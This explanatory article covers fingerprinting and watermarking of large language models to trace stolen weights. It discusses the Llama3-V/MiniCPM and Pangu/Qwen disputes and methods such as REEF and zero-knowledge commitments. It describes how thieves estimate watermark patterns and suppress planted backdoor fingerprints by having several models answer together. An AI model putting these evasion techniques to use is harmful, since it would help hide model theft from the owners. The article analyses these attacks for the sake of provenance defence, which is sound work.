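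The watermark scheme held up best. The owner trains the model to favour certain word pairs in answers on a subject such as health, then measures how often those pairs appear. A thief can estimate the favoured pairs by comparing the model's probabilities with those of another model. After the attack, 35 of every 100 health answers still showed the pattern at a strength that fewer than 1 in 100 unmarked answers would reach. This is still strong evidence, although answers on the same subject share many word pairs and so are not independent.

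This result fits with the scheme's own tests. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* reports that the mark survived fine-tuning and paraphrasing of the answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) similarly trains the model to organise its answers on a chosen subject in particular ways. The owner tests a suspect model with ordinary questions on that subject and needs only the text of the replies, so a thief has no strange question to filter or fixed word to block. A thief who collected enough answers might still learn the pattern, as happened with the watermark.

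*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer attack, in which a thief lets several models answer together to suppress a planted reply that only one of them has learned. Nasery and colleagues had assumed that the thief had no other model of equal quality.

Nasery and colleagues left out methods that compare weights or activations, so most of the evidence that HuRef and REEF resist a determined thief comes from the people who designed them.

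### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In 2024 a project team at Stanford released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about pictures. Developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a similar Chinese model, accused the team of copying it. They reported that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips and misread the same ones as their model. They had trained their model to read these characters on their own unpublished scans.

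This skill served as a fingerprint, although nobody had planted it for that purpose. It was better evidence than a high similarity between the weights would have been, because both models were built on Meta's Llama 3 and their language parts would have been similar even without copying.

The Stanford team apologised, according to a Global Times report that Nasery and colleagues cite, and the model soon disappeared from the web. Anyone could see the evidence by trying Llama3-V, and the team did not contest it for long, so no court or formal test was needed.

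### Pangu and Qwen

The second dispute concerned Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, which Huawei published on 30 June 2025. Days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which used a statistical measure to argue that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it uses only some of its weights for each token. Developers can make one by copying and rearranging parts of an ordinary model, and the paper alleged that Huawei had done so.

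Every layer of such a model has four attention matrices. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each matrix's weights, which measures how spread out the weights are. This gives four curves for each model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They then correlated the curves of different models, stretching the shorter curve when the models had different numbers of layers.

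The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Among twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Curves were nearly identical for models known to share an origin, such as an older Qwen model and the mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba's team made from it.

These checks show that the method can detect a real descendant, but Yoon and colleagues don't report how often it would wrongly flag a model that wasn't copied. The spread of the weights changes gradually from layer to layer, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. Correlations within the Qwen family ran as high as 0.9, so similar training methods might produce a correlation close to Pangu's. Yoon and colleagues also reduce billions of weights to a few dozen numbers per curve and report no direct comparison of the weights or activations, although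 both models were public.

A second piece of evidence came from Huawei's released code. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, reports that it contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but not that it reused the weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). The lab also said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That would account for the copyright notice.

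The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained. The author gave no name there and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, so Huawei could not easily question anyone about the method. None of these accounts mentions an independent test, and the public evidence does not settle whether copying occurred. The correlation is a good reason to run a stronger test such as REEF on both models, but it is too weak to establish copying by itself.

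### From a match to a remedy

Outsiders could examine Llama3-V and Pangu because their developers had released them. If a company runs a copied model behind an online service, HuRef, REEF and the measure used against Pangu work only if the company hands over the weights. Otherwise the original model's owner has to rely on planted answers, which the company can suppress, or on a chance quirk like the bamboo characters.

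Zeng and colleagues propose that a company publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, with a zero-knowledge proof that its dog-picture fingerprint and its service's answers both come from those weights. Outsiders could then check the model's origin without seeing the weights. A thief has no reason to do this voluntarily, so a regulator or large customers would have to require it.

Both sides also need to agree on the test before they know the result. For planted fingerprints, they must settle how many answers have to match, and there must be proof that the owner chose those answers in advance. Chain & Hash makes false claims harder by deriving its answers from the questions through a cryptographic chain. For natural fingerprints, they would need a threshold set using many unrelated models and many known descendants, including siblings. HonestAGI instead chose its measure and interpreted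 the result itself.

Proof of a model's origin may come too late to stop the weights from spreading. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The head of Mistral confirmed that it came from a private model his company had shared with early customers. His confirmation established the origin without a fingerprint, but by then anyone could have downloaded the weights.
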